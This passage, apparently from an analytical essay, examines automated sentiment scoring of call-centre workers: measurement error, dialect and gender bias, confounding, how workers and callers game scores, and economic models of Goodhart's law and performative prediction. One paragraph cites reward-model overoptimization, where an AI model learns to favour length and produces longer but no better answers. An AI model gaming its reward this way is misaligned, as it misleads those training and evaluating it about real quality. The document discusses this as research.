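Very short turns are also hard to measure acoustically. Michael and colleagues computed 88 standard voice measures on half-second stretches, about the length of a typical one-word answer, taken from longer turns. None of the 88 reached 0.70 on a scale of repeatability where 1 is perfect. So if the software relies on such measures, it is doubtful that its score for a one-word answer describes even the sound of the voice.

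Longer speech has a different problem. Researchers often describe feelings on two scales, arousal (how worked up somebody is) and valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is). Halmai and Gosztolya (2026), in *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, trained models on about 100 hours of Mandarin speech from public recordings and compared their predictions on new clips with annotators' ratings. The correlation was 0.61 for arousal but only 0.37 for valence. Squaring these figures shows that the predictions account for about 37% of the variation in arousal and 14% in valence. Sentiment mainly concerns valence, so a system that relies on the voice may be better at noticing that a caller is worked up than at telling whether the caller is thrilled or furious.

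In *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025), one call-centre worker said that an emotion tool relied on volume alone and often treated a customer's normal volume as a bad attitude. Most of the workers in the study ignored the tool's tags and said they could easily tell how a customer felt.

### Errors that depend on who is speaking

Errors can start with the transcript. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues at Hume AI, 2026) tested transcription systems and found that they failed on real-world accents, emotion and noise in ways that established tests on clean speech don't capture.

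Dialect can also mislead a model even when every word is correct. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected labels for 875 tweets from the Los Angeles area, about half of them with many features of African American Vernacular English. Only African American annotators who speak the dialect provided the labels used for that half. Among tweets that contained no anger, SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected it in 25% of those in General American English and 60% of those in the African American dialect. GPT-4o-mini made fewer such errors overall, but it made them 2.8 times as often on the dialect as on General American English, and missed joy four times as often.

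The absolute rates for SpanEmo may be inflated, because Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present at any score of 0.05 or more. That threshold is a weaker explanation for the gap between the dialects, since it was the same for every tweet. Like the models, annotators who did not speak the dialect reacted more strongly to profanity that its speakers often use without anger. If a vendor trains a model on labels from such annotators, the model will probably learn their mistake. The study used tweets, though, and I know of no reason to expect exactly the same gap in phone calls.

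Gender matters too, though the evidence is more mixed. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) reports that text classifiers missed men's emotions more often, even when neither the annotators nor the model was given the writer's gender. *CO-VADA* (2025) cites earlier work in which speech systems classified women's emotions more accurately than men's. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that human raters scored women about 0.055 higher than men on a 0-to-1 arousal scale in recordings by actors, after adjusting for the emotion and intensity the actors were asked to perform. The raters may have been biased, or the women may have performed more intensely. Call-centre software that missed men's warmth would score male workers too low, and if it missed male callers' anger, it would score the workers who served them too high.

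Some comparisons show no gap. Borre, Wold and colleagues (2025), in *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*, asked 12 teenagers and 12 adults over 55 to perform emotions in Danish and English, and found no significant difference by age or language. With only 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Halmai and Gosztolya also found that, for valence, a model trained on English podcasts needed only 20 hours of Mandarin to match one trained on 100 hours of Mandarin. Vendors may therefore be able to reduce differences between languages with a fairly small set of local labels.

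### Who gets the credit or blame?

Even a perfect measure of a caller's feelings would not show how well the worker had done. In *Untangling the Relationship between Displayed Emotions and Organizational Sales* (1988), Robert Sutton and Anat Rafaeli studied 576 convenience stores. Observers posing as customers recorded whether clerks greeted people, thanked them, smiled and made eye contact. Sutton and Rafaeli expected stores with friendlier clerks to sell more, but those stores sold less.

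They then spent time in stores, talked to managers, and concluded that pace explained the result. A crowded store sells a lot, and its clerks and customers keep their exchanges brief because people are waiting. In a quiet store, a chat helps to pass the time. When they returned to the original data, they found that clerks in busier stores did display less friendliness. This is an example of confounding, where a third factor affects two things and makes one look like the cause of the other. The first result therefore doesn't show that clerks should stop smiling.

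Call centres have similar confounders. When a broadband network fails, callers are angry, queues are long and workers rush, so sentiment and problem-solving both fall even if neither affects the other. In EmoWOZ-CS, gratitude made up 34.5% of the emotion labels in customers' replies to an explanation, but only 11.3% after an expression of empathy. Explanations may work better, but agents also tend to express empathy just after a complaint, before the problem is solved.

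The same problem can reverse a ranking of workers. Suppose agent A takes calls from queue A, where callers are disputing bills, and agent B takes calls from queue B, where callers are placing orders:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's score at the start | −20 | +10 |
| Change during the call | +15 | +5 |
| Final score | −5 | +15 |

Agent A improves callers' moods three times as much as Agent B but scores 20 points lower. Scoring more calls would only measure this misleading gap more precisely. If each agent took half their calls from each queue and changed callers' moods by the same amounts as before, A would average +10 and B 0. The ranking would then be right, and the 10-point gap would equal the difference in how much the two agents improve callers' moods.

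Ranking agents by how much the score changes during the call would also put A first, but it would inflate A's result, because callers who start very low have more room to improve and some calm down whoever answers. The opening score may also include the agent's own first few sentences. Assigning calls at random among agents who can handle them is better where practical. Comparing only agents on the same queue at the same hours is a rougher substitute.

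The caller's mood may also depend on what happened earlier in the contact. Many companies send customers first to a chatbot, which may misunderstand them several times before passing them to a person. In EmoWOZ-CS, where customers had been told they were talking to a machine, anger made up 24.2% of the emotion labels in replies to an inappropriate response. A chatbot that handles the easy requests also leaves workers with the harder ones. Unless the employer records the caller's mood at the handover, the chatbot's failure will count against the worker who takes over.

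## How do workers and callers change their behaviour when tone is scored?

Workers whose tone is scored may get better at the job, or may find easier ways to raise their scores. They can adjust their voices, choose words that score well, avoid difficult callers or tamper with the record. They can also refuse to cooperate, or quit. Few studies have directly measured how workers game sentiment scores, and no published study seems to have compared calls from before and after an employer introduced them to work out how much of any rise came from better service. The evidence comes mostly from recorded calls that people assessed with checklists, fieldwork in older call centres, and workers' own accounts.

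### Skill, words and tone

Renzo Bahala, a 21-year-old trainee at the outsourcing company Concentrix in the Philippines, answers calls for a US credit-card company. He told Rest of World, a publication about technology outside the West, that software grades every call. It scores his tone, his pitch, the mood of the call and his use of positive language. It also checks whether he interrupts, how long he keeps the caller on hold and how quickly he solves the problem.

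Some of the scored behaviours are worth improving anyway. Most callers would prefer a worker who interrupts less, and the MetLife worker who said voice prompts had helped her slow down may have gained a real skill. But the evidence that scoring builds skill comes mainly from testimonials like hers.

Bahala also described an easier method, in which he nudges customers towards replies that score well, such as "yes", "perfect" and "great". This makes the score less reliable than adding warm words of his own does, because it changes the evidence of how the caller felt. If a worker asks "Would Tuesday be perfect?", a reply of "perfect" is almost no evidence of the caller's feelings.

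Bahala has reasons to try to steer callers' words. He gets a demerit for each stutter, pause, mispronounced word or departure from the script. His base pay is fixed, but he said that repeated poor results could mean probation, no incentive pay or dismissal. At his previous call centre, people checked calls at random, so an occasional mistake or longer conversation could go unnoticed. A second Concentrix worker, who spoke anonymously, also described software that judges every call, and said that a live assistant sometimes prompts the worker to deliver a statement with empathy. Only Bahala described steering callers' words, so his account shows that the method exists but not how many workers use it. Concentrix did not respond to the publication's questions.

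There is better evidence that workers choose words to satisfy a checklist. In Hultgren's recordings, for example, Scottish workers repeated callers' names far more often than they made small talk. Human assessors assessed those calls, and there was no comparison group of unassessed workers. Still, the recordings show what workers did, which an interview can't.

It is harder to tell whether a change in tone counts as gaming. A worker who sounds cheerful because the employer wants it is doing what the job requires, and callers may like it. The worker is gaming the score if they change their tone to raise the software's score in a way that does nothing for the caller, or makes the call worse.

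Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 American workers in 2021 about software that infers emotions (*Emotion AI at Work*, 2023). Six of them, including three customer service representatives, believed their employers already used it. One of the representatives said that if she didn't sound perky enough during a call, the software would send her a "whisper" telling her to smile more. A teacher whose employer analysed her face and voice during remote lessons said she lowered her voice and controlled her expressions so that the software wouldn't detect stress or her disagreement with an automated lesson plan.

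The teacher was performing partly to keep her feelings private, a motive that the older research on emotional labour mostly missed. A worker like this may sound calm whether or not she is, so the score becomes a worse measure of her feelings just when her employer starts paying attention to it.

The other nine participants only imagined how they would react, so their answers are evidence of attitudes more than behaviour. The six who had experience could report only what they knew of their employers' systems. Roemmich and colleagues recruited people who were aware of some kind of monitoring at work, without mentioning emotion software, which reduces the risk that only its angriest critics volunteered. But six people are too few to show how common any of this is.

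Researchers could measure more directly whether tone scoring widens the gap between the emotions workers feel and those they express. In *Emotion Regulation in Customer Service Roles* (Totterdell and Holman, 2003), 18 call-centre workers used pocket computers to rate both every two hours for two weeks. Researchers could repeat this before and after an employer introduces tone scoring.

### Avoiding calls, faking records and refusing

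Workers can also change which calls they handle. The sociologist Diane van den Broek described how workers in Australian call centres left callers in the queue, passed them to another department or hung up on them, which the workers called "flicking". The worker in Hultgren's study who deliberately cut his calls short did something milder. In both cases managers cared a great deal about the speed and number of calls.

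A sentiment score gives workers a different reason to get rid of a caller. Somebody disputing a bill will probably sound unhappy from the first sentence, and a transfer may move the bad ending onto a colleague's record. Some workers very likely do this, but there seems to be no good documentation of it for sentiment scores. An employer could fairly easily check whether workers transfer more of the callers who start out angry once the scores have consequences for them.

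Workers in older call centres also faked records often enough to attract researchers' attention. Kate Mulholland's 2004 study of an Irish call centre, which has "slammin', scammin', smokin' an' leavin'" in its title, describes workers who faked sales, took unofficial smoking breaks and quit. Workers who control the invitations to satisfaction surveys can similarly send them only to contented callers. The fieldwork is good evidence that workers manipulated sales records, but most of the evidence about survey invitations is anecdotal.

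Some workers keep things out of the record without falsifying it. One call-centre worker told Roemmich and colleagues that he and his coworkers complained about the emotion software only in person, because they didn't want the company to have a digital trace. His manager sometimes overheard but stayed neutral. An employer that checked only recorded conversations could therefore conclude that its staff had accepted the system.

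Open refusal has a longer history. Taylor and Bain described how workers at two call centres used jokes to mock their managers, and how union activists at one of them used humour to weaken management's authority while recruiting members. The worker who described the secret complaints also said that staff had to sign a form consenting to webcam monitoring of their emotions if they wanted to stay, and that one colleague left over it. This is a second-hand account of one departure. *Display Rules and Strain in Service Jobs* (Grandey and Fisk, 2004) offers broader evidence from a survey and experiments. Service workers who thought their employer's control of their emotional displays was unfair were more likely to intend to quit, though many people who intend to quit stay, especially where other jobs are scarce.

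### What it costs workers

The best evidence that enforced cheerfulness has drawbacks comes from an experiment by Goldberg and Grandey, *Display rules versus display autonomy* (2007). Participants played call-centre workers, dealt with three "customers" and filled in an order form. Goldberg and Grandey told some of them to be enthusiastic and hide frustration, and let the others express themselves as they liked. The first group reported more exhaustion afterwards and made more errors on the form.

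Surface acting explained the extra exhaustion but not the errors, which seemed to result directly from the display rule, perhaps because monitoring one's own voice takes attention away from the order. The one hostile customer increased exhaustion overall and errors on that call, but the display rule did not significantly increase these effects.

The participants took three calls in a simulation, so we can't tell from the experiment what happens after a year in the job. It also tested an instruction to sound cheerful, without any scoring software. But the errors matter for anyone who plans to score tone, because a caller whose order is wrong has had a worse call even if it sounded pleasant.

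In a study of monitoring published in 2002, David Holman, Claire Chissick and Peter Totterdell surveyed 347 workers at two British call centres. Workers who found the monitoring intense reported much worse well-being. Those who received prompt feedback against clear criteria, and who believed the monitoring was meant to develop rather than punish them, reported better well-being. The link between intense monitoring and poor well-being was weaker among workers with more control over their jobs or more supportive supervisors.

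These are associations from a questionnaire, and an unhappy worker may also perceive the same monitoring as more intense. Jeske and Santuzzi's *Monitoring what and how* has the same limitation. It found that close monitoring by camera or recording was also associated with lower job satisfaction and weaker commitment to the employer among 190 student workers.

How managers use the monitoring probably matters as much as the technology. *Display Rule "Regulators"* (2005) found that exhaustion among 940 call-centre employees varied by supervisor, even within the same job. *Collective Voice and Worker Well-being* (O'Brady and Doellgast, 2021) combined interviews with data on 1,894 US call-centre workers and concluded that unions could reduce emotional exhaustion by securing fairer monitoring that aims to develop staff. Scoring every call seems likely to make monitoring feel more intense. It could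 also give workers faster and clearer feedback, but not if managers understand the software as poorly as Pannini and Benassi's interviewees reported.

Employers can also cause the bad tone they mark down. Moulin and Mainhagu (2013) found that when French call-centre workers sometimes failed to show the required emotions, the main causes were heavy workloads, the time of the call, limits on call length, little freedom in how to answer, and no chance to step away after a difficult call. If scores are low late in a busy shift, a five-minute break might help more than coaching.

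Other AI systems may be adding to the strain. *S. Korea* (Lee, 2026) reports a union survey of 168 South Korean call-centre workers from September to November 2025. Workers reported an average of 8.55 complaints a day before their employers introduced AI and 10.08 afterwards, an 18% increase. About 63% had dealt with complaints that the AI systems caused, and 61% said working conditions had got worse. Only 1.5% reported any consultation between management and workers before the systems arrived.

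The survey asked about AI in general, so it isn't evidence about tone scoring. Its estimates of complaints also depend on workers' memories, and a union federation ran it. But if automated systems send workers angrier callers, those workers will have to act more cheerful to get the same score. Oder (2023) reached a compatible conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and the Quest for Sociological and Political Imagination*, based on interviews in a Viennese call centre where flawed automated tools had increased workers' emotional labour.

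Individual accounts may show effects that the averages leave out. One representative told Roemmich and colleagues that the emotion software "drains the snot out of" her. A healthcare aide described a colleague whose pregnancy affected her mood. When the employer asked the colleague about her negative emotions and lack of warmth towards patients, she felt forced to explain that she was pregnant. The aide said the employer eventually told the colleague to improve or quit.

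### When sounding upset pays

Callers may also change their behaviour if they learn that a company uses their tone to decide who gets a refund, a discount or a more senior member of staff. *When Emotion AI Meets Strategic Users* (Yu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studies this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what other people will do. The description below follows an earlier version, which appears in full in the doctoral dissertation *Algorithms and User Behaviors* (Yu, 2023).

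The players are a company and its callers. Each caller has two traits that the company can't see. Natural intensity, η, is how upset the caller would sound with nothing to gain from it. Gaming ability, γ, is how easily the caller can exaggerate. The company wants to match the help it gives, y, to η. It moves first by committing to a rule:

y = β₀ + β(x + e)

Here x is how upset the caller chooses to sound, and e is the software's error. The weight β is how strongly tone affects the help a caller gets, so a company with β = 0 gives every caller the same help. The constant β₀ raises or lowers everyone's help by the same amount.

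The caller then chooses x to maximise the expected value of

s·y − (x − η)²/γ

The first term is the value of the help, where s is how much a unit of it matters to the caller. The second is the cost of exaggerating, which rises faster the further the caller goes beyond what comes naturally. One more unit of displayed anger brings sβ in expected benefit and costs 2(x − η)/γ, so the caller stops where the two are equal:

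x = η + sβγ/2

Callers therefore exaggerate more when they have more at stake, when tone counts for more, and when they are better at exaggerating. The error e doesn't affect how much they exaggerate, because its average is the same however upset they sound.

The company's loss is the average of (y − η)² + λx². The first term is the loss from giving people too much or too little. The second, the spillover, is the harm that displayed anger does in its own right, as when an angry public review puts off other customers. A larger λ means the same anger does the company more harm. In equilibrium, the company chooses the β and β₀ that minimise its loss, given how callers will respond.

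If all callers exaggerated by the same amount, the company could subtract that amount using β₀. It can't do this when some callers are better at gaming the score than others, because a moderately upset caller who performs well may sound the same as a very upset caller who doesn't.

Putting at least some weight on tone pays whenever

λ < 2·Var(η) / (s·E[ηγ])

where Var(η) measures how much callers differ in natural intensity, and E[ηγ] is the average of natural intensity times gaming ability. (It can also pay slightly above this threshold in some cases where naturally upset callers tend to be better at exaggerating.) The reasoning is about small weights. If β is tiny, the gain from better matching is proportional to β, while the losses from software errors and uneven exaggeration are proportional to β², which is much smaller. The spillover grows in proportion to β, though, so it can cancel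 the gain. With no spillover, some positive weight always beats ignoring tone, no matter how noisy the software is.

That last result is weaker than it may sound because the model leaves out the price of the software, which could exceed the gain. Yu also suggests that a private phone call might have no spillover, but a worker on the line would have to listen to the extra anger. The dissertation counts harm to employees only when it compares the software with human staff.

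A more basic problem is the model's assumption that the company should respond to natural intensity. Potteiger's unhappy but polite customer with the stuck refund would have a low η. Even with a perfect detector and no gaming, the company would give that customer less than a loud caller with a smaller problem.

### A numerical example

Suppose half the callers are like Ann, who is naturally very upset but a poor actor (η = 6, γ = 1), and half are like Ben, who is mildly upset but exaggerates easily (η = 2, γ = 3). Let s = 2, with no spillover.

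If the company ignores tone, it does best to give everyone 4 units of help. Ann gets 2 too few and Ben 2 too many, so the average squared error is 4.

With perfectly accurate software, the company's best weight is β = 1. Ann then sounds like a 7 and Ben like a 5. The company subtracts 2 from each and gives Ann 5 and Ben 3, which cuts the average squared error to 1. But the effort of exaggerating reduces Ann's payoff by 1²/1 = 1 and Ben's by 3²/3 = 3. Ann ends up slightly better off than when the company ignored tone (9 instead of 8), and Ben ends up much worse off (3 instead of 8).

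If Ben alone stopped exaggerating, he would sound like a 2 and get nothing. Yu compares this to a "rat race", in which callers exaggerate because the company already discounts for exaggeration.

The table adds up the company's loss and the callers' average cost of exaggerating under four policies:

| Policy | Weight on tone (β) | Company's loss | Callers' cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore tone | 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
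| Accurate software | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Noisy software (errors with a standard deviation of 1) | 0.69 | 1.68 | 0.94 | 2.62 |
| Accurate software, weight capped at 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.56 | 0.50 | 2.06 |

In this example the noisy software is worse for the company but better overall. Noise makes tone riskier to rely on, so the company puts less weight on it, and callers have less reason to exaggerate. In general, a little more noise reduces the total loss if the curvature of the company's loss at its chosen weight is less than s² times the average gaming ability. (Here the curvature is 4 and the threshold is 8.) The more callers have at stake, therefore, the more likely it is that weaker software is better for society.

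*How Can (A)I Help You?*, an article about the research from the Texas McCombs business school, suggests that noise makes the system harder to game and so may discourage customers from trying. In the dissertation, noise has this effect only because the company relies less on tone. A company that bought a worse detector but gave tone the same weight would get just as much exaggeration and more errors.

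In the example, capping the weight on tone works better than adding noise because it reduces exaggeration without causing random mistakes. Yu shows that any company that uses tone will give it more weight than is best for the company and callers together, and argues for this kind of regulation. The company in the example wouldn't adopt a cap voluntarily because its own loss would rise from 1.00 to 1.56.

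Spillover changes the answer more sharply. In the example, the company should ignore tone altogether if λ is above two-thirds. That threshold would fall to about 0.22 if the help were worth three times as much to callers, so tone is least useful where callers care most about the result.

The published version also considers a company that uses the software to monitor its own workers. *When Emotion AI Meets Strategic Users* reports that noise may increase the company's profit in this case, whereas it always makes the company worse off in the dissertation's model of callers.

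### Do callers exaggerate in practice?

The model shows what self-interested callers would do if they understood the rule. Real callers may not know that tone matters, or may dislike pretending. *Chatbots in Disguise* reports two laboratory experiments on complaints to a food-delivery platform, each with two rounds. The researchers randomly assigned participants to deal with a chatbot, an agent based on ChatGPT, a human, or an agent whose identity was not disclosed.

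Only the group that didn't know what it was dealing with showed significant strategic behaviour. People in that group reported feeling less negative than the others but expressed themselves more negatively, and they gave the lowest satisfaction ratings. A sentiment score would have made them look angrier than they said they were. This difference corresponds to the gap between x and η in the model.

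But participants who knew they were talking to a chatbot showed no significant sign of exaggerating their complaints. Perhaps people exaggerate more when they are unsure who is judging them, or perhaps the experiments were too small to detect weaker effects in the other groups. The experiments also varied the identity of the agent, while the model predicts what happens when tone has more or less effect on the help callers get. A company could test that prediction by randomly varying the weight given to tone, telling callers about it, and checking whether those with similar problems sound angrier when the weight is higher.

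## Why does a score lose its meaning once people are rewarded for it?

One reason for Goodhart's law is that most jobs have several parts and an employer can measure only some of them, so rewarding the measured parts draws effort away from the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out the standard economic theory of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They began with the debate over paying teachers by test results, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking and drill the skills on the test.

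### Solving problems and sounding warm

Suppose a call-centre worker has 10 units of effort, E, to split between solving callers' problems (s) and sounding warm (t). The caller's benefit, B, and the worker's score, M, are

B = 4√s + 2√t

M = √s + 3√t

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of effort on a task adds less than the one before. Callers want both warmth and a solved problem, but they care more about the solution. The software can detect warmth more easily than it can tell a right answer from a wrong one, so most of the score's weight is on tone.

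A worker who wants to help callers will shift effort to whichever task adds more benefit per extra unit of effort, until the two rates are equal. Extra effort on solving adds benefit at a rate of 2/√s and extra effort on warmth at a rate of 1/√t, so the rates are equal when s is four times t. A worker who wants a high score does the same calculation with the score M and makes t nine times s.

| | Solving (s) | Tone (t) | Caller's benefit (B) | Score (M) |
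|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving the caller | 8 | 2 | 14.1 | 7.1 |
| Chasing the score | 1 | 9 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The score rises by 41% and the caller's benefit falls by 29%, although the worker has told no lies and is working as hard as before. A bonus might also make people work harder, but with effort split this way, the total would have to double, to 20 units, before callers were as well off as at the start.

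A manager might test the score by checking whether workers with higher scores also serve callers better. Suppose workers differ only in E, because some are more energetic than others, and all split their effort in the same proportions. For every worker, B is twice M while they are serving callers and equal to M once they chase the score. The correlation between B and M is 1 in both cases, so the test would not reveal that each point of score now stands for half as much benefit. A manager who still used the old ratio would credit a worker who scores 10 with a benefit of 20, when the actual benefit is 10.

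The correlation can also mislead in the other direction. If every worker has 10 units of effort but only half of them chase the score, the chasers have higher scores and lower benefits, and the correlation is −1. So the correlation depends on how workers differ. To find the loss, the manager has to measure B itself before and after the change.

### When is a fixed wage better?

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's own model, which is starker than this example, the employer can measure only one of two tasks, and the more attention the worker gives one, the harder it is to attend to the other. Without a bonus, the worker will still do a certain amount of work and has no preference about how to divide it, so they divide it as the employer wishes. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. Any bonus would pull all of the worker's attention to the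 measured task, even if the employer measured that task perfectly.

Their example was a builder renovating a house. The owner can easily check whether the work finishes on time, but not "courtesy, attention to detail, or helpful advice". Vendors of sentiment software in effect offer to measure courtesy. But if correct answers and lasting solutions are still unmeasured, a bonus for courtesy can crowd them out, just as a bonus for speed can crowd out courtesy.

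Much depends on whether the two tasks compete for the worker's effort. In a more general version of the model, the best bonus rate for the measured task has the same sign as

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the worker's cost function, is how much effort the worker takes away from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. If it is large, the employer should pay little or no bonus. If it is negative, effort on one task makes the other easier, and the employer should pay a bigger bonus than it otherwise would. Letting callers finish their sentences may be an example of the negative case, because it sounds patient and also helps the worker find out what is wrong. Reciting sympathetic phrases takes time away from solving the problem. A bonus for not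 interrupting is therefore easier to defend than a bonus for warm words, even if the same software measures both.

The case for a fixed wage also depends on workers being willing to help callers without a bonus. This assumption fits the agents who told Hultgren and Korczynski that they enjoyed helping people. For a worker who would otherwise do almost nothing, even a bonus tied to a flawed measure might work better than a fixed wage.

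Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives and the others in another job with weak ones. A call centre could, for example, pay one team a bonus for processing address changes quickly and pay the team that handles complaints a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research finding that when it was hard to measure what each person had sold, American electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff instead of using independent agents on commission. That fits the theory, but it is only indirect evidence about paying people for their tone.

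### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Shifting effort is only one way a score can diverge from its target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They don't discuss call centres, but a likely case of each is easy to find there.

The regressional form happens even if nobody reacts to the score. A score is partly luck, so an employer who promotes the top scorers selects for luck as well as skill. Suppose workers' true averages have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a five-call average typically misses a worker's true average by about 7. Someone who scores 20 points above the mean is then probably only about 14 points better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule (the formula for updating an estimate on new evidence)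 gives the correction from 20 to 14. Manheim and Garrabrant say it can't be avoided. Both can be true because the correction improves the employer's estimate but doesn't remove the luck from the score.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of selecting for a high score depends on how often the measure is very far from the goal. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Suppose a transcription system occasionally attributes a recorded hold message to the caller, and the message thanks them 30 times. A keyword system would give that call a very high score, and a manager who picked the year's ten highest-scoring calls as training examples might choose only calls with this error.

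In the extremal form, people push the score into a range where nobody has checked what it means. Callers may prefer a worker who uses their name once to one who never does, but we can infer very little from that about the call in which one of Hultgren's agents used it seven times. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two versions of this problem. In the first, the relationship between the score and what it is meant to measure was a curve all along, and looked straight only because the early data covered such a small part of it. In the second, something new happens at the extreme, as when a caller who has heard the same apology five times concludes that the worker is reading from a screen and stops believing anything else the worker says.

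The causal form occurs when someone tries to improve the target by raising a measure that is correlated with it but doesn't cause it. Callers tend to say thank you when their problems are solved, but an agent can't solve a problem by getting the caller to say thank you. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI training. Longer answers are often better because they contain more information, so a reward model learns to favour length, and the AI model trained against it produces longer answers that are no better.

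Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. In one version, the reward creates the second party's motive. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a story about people in colonial India who bred cobras to kill because the authorities paid for dead ones. Renzo Bahala, who steers callers towards words like "perfect", is a fairly clear call-centre case, because he would have no reason to do it if nobody scored the call. In the other version, the second party already has a motive and uses the measure to pursue it, as callers do if they sound angrier to get a refund.

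These forms often occur together, but they need different remedies. Collecting more data helps when a score is high by luck, but it does little when a worker has learned to prompt the caller.

### When does a score reward real improvement?

Strategic classification is the study of people who change the information a scoring rule uses about them to get a better result. Much of the early research treated every such change as harmful. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) pointed out that evaluators want some of this effort, and asked which rules encourage it.

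In their main example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. Studying improves both marks. Cheating improves only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet improves only the homework mark. An hour of cheating or copying may raise its one mark by more than an hour of studying would, but the teacher can often weight the two marks so that studying is still the best use of a student's time.

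A call centre could do something similar with two measures, the sentiment score and the share of callers who don't ring back within a week. Suppose an hour of effort has these effects, in points:

| Use of an hour | Sentiment score | No repeat call |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems | +2 | +2 |
| Adding warm phrases | +3 | 0 |
| Telling callers to wait a fortnight before ringing again | 0 | +3 |

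If pay depends only on sentiment, warm phrases earn 3 points an hour and solving problems earns 2. If pay depends equally on both measures, solving problems still earns 2 points an hour, but each trick earns only 1.5. Solving problems earns the most whenever the weight on sentiment is between one-third and two-thirds.

If each trick is worth 5 points instead of 3, one of them earns at least 2.5 points an hour whatever the weights, so solving always earns less. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a cleverer formula wouldn't help either, as long as it never penalises a worker for doing better on a measure. The worker can get the same result as an hour of solving by spending 0.4 hours on each trick, which leaves 0.2 hours to spare. In general, if workers can do at least as well on every measure by replacing the effort an employer wants with less effort of other kinds, no such formula will get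 that effort from them. If they can't, a simple weighted sum is enough.

A second measure helps if good work raises both measures and each trick raises only one. A trick that raises both is more dangerous. For example, passing angry callers to a colleague might improve a worker's sentiment score and keep repeat calls off the worker's record. If an hour of passing on callers added 3 points to each measure, and an hour of solving problems added less to each, no choice of weights would make solving problems the better option.

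The theorem assumes that workers know the rule and respond to it perfectly, and that the employer knows how much each kind of effort adds to each measure. Neither assumption is very realistic in a call centre, where workers have seen their scores drop without explanation. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the theory to people who don't fully understand the rule or what affects their results. Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that an employer could prevent gaming by keeping the formula secret, because people work out the rule from the decisions they see, and those with inside knowledge gain an advantage. Secrecy also makes it harder for an honest worker to learn what to improve.

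### When a score changes its own data

A company that notices its score has become less accurate will usually retrain the model on recent calls, but the workers on those calls were already responding to the old score. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of this problem in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects someone to default may charge them a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

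Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. In Perdomo and colleagues' theory, the data people produce depend on which model is in use. Retraining means fitting a new model to those data, putting it to use, collecting the new data and fitting again. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it brings about, so that retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would predict better once that other model was in use and the data had changed in response, and a stable model is not necessarily optimal.

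Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a stable model if a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data and certain other conditions hold. Without those conditions, retraining may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantees to more kinds of problem. The theory covers strategic classification as a special case, but it makes assumptions about how smoothly the data respond and doesn't model what people want, as *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes.

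A model can be stable under retraining and still leave callers worse off. Suppose that after the workers in the first example start chasing the score, the company somehow measures the true benefit of every call and retrains the model to predict it. All the workers now put nine times as much effort into tone as into solving, so B equals √s + 3√t exactly, which is the old formula for M. The model has no error to correct, so retraining can leave it as it is. It is performatively stable, and also performatively optimal because no model can have an error below zero, but callers are still 29% worse off.

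The right formula, 4√s + 2√t, would fit the new data equally well, because solving and tone always rise and fall together in those data. Results from a few workers whose pay didn't depend on the score would show which formula is right. With 10 units of effort, each of them would produce a benefit of 14.1, where the model predicted 7.1.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that come back never give a reason to change the model. They also point out that a model can reduce its error either by learning to predict people better or by steering them into behaviour that is easier to predict. If every worker recites the same cheerful script, the sentiment score becomes easy to predict, though nobody has learned anything about the service.

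### What retraining can recover

Retraining works better when something in the data doesn't depend on the model. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studied cases in which the average outcome is

αf* + βh

Here f* is a stable signal, such as a video's quality, and h is the model's current prediction. The numbers α and β set how strongly each affects the outcome.

Suppose a company predicts how satisfied each worker's callers will be, then sends easier callers to the workers with the highest predictions. One worker's own skill raises satisfaction 4 points above average, and the routing adds half of whatever the model predicts (so αf* = 4 and β = 0.5). The first model, fitted before the routing began, predicts 4. The routing adds 2, so the outcome is 6. The retrained model predicts 6, which raises the outcome to 7. The next retraining raises it to 7.5, and further rounds bring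 it closer to 8. At 8 the prediction is correct, but half of it comes from the easier callers.

Hardt shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to separate a worker's own contribution from the model's influence on the results, whose strength is β. If the first three predictions are 4, 6 and 7, the second step is half the size of the first, so β is 0.5 and the worker's own contribution is 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4. If β is 1 or more, the predictions grow without limit, but a large enough penalty on big predictions makes them converge to a fixed multiple of the worker's own contribution. So if β is the same for everyone, retraining ranks workers correctly even when the model strongly influences the results.

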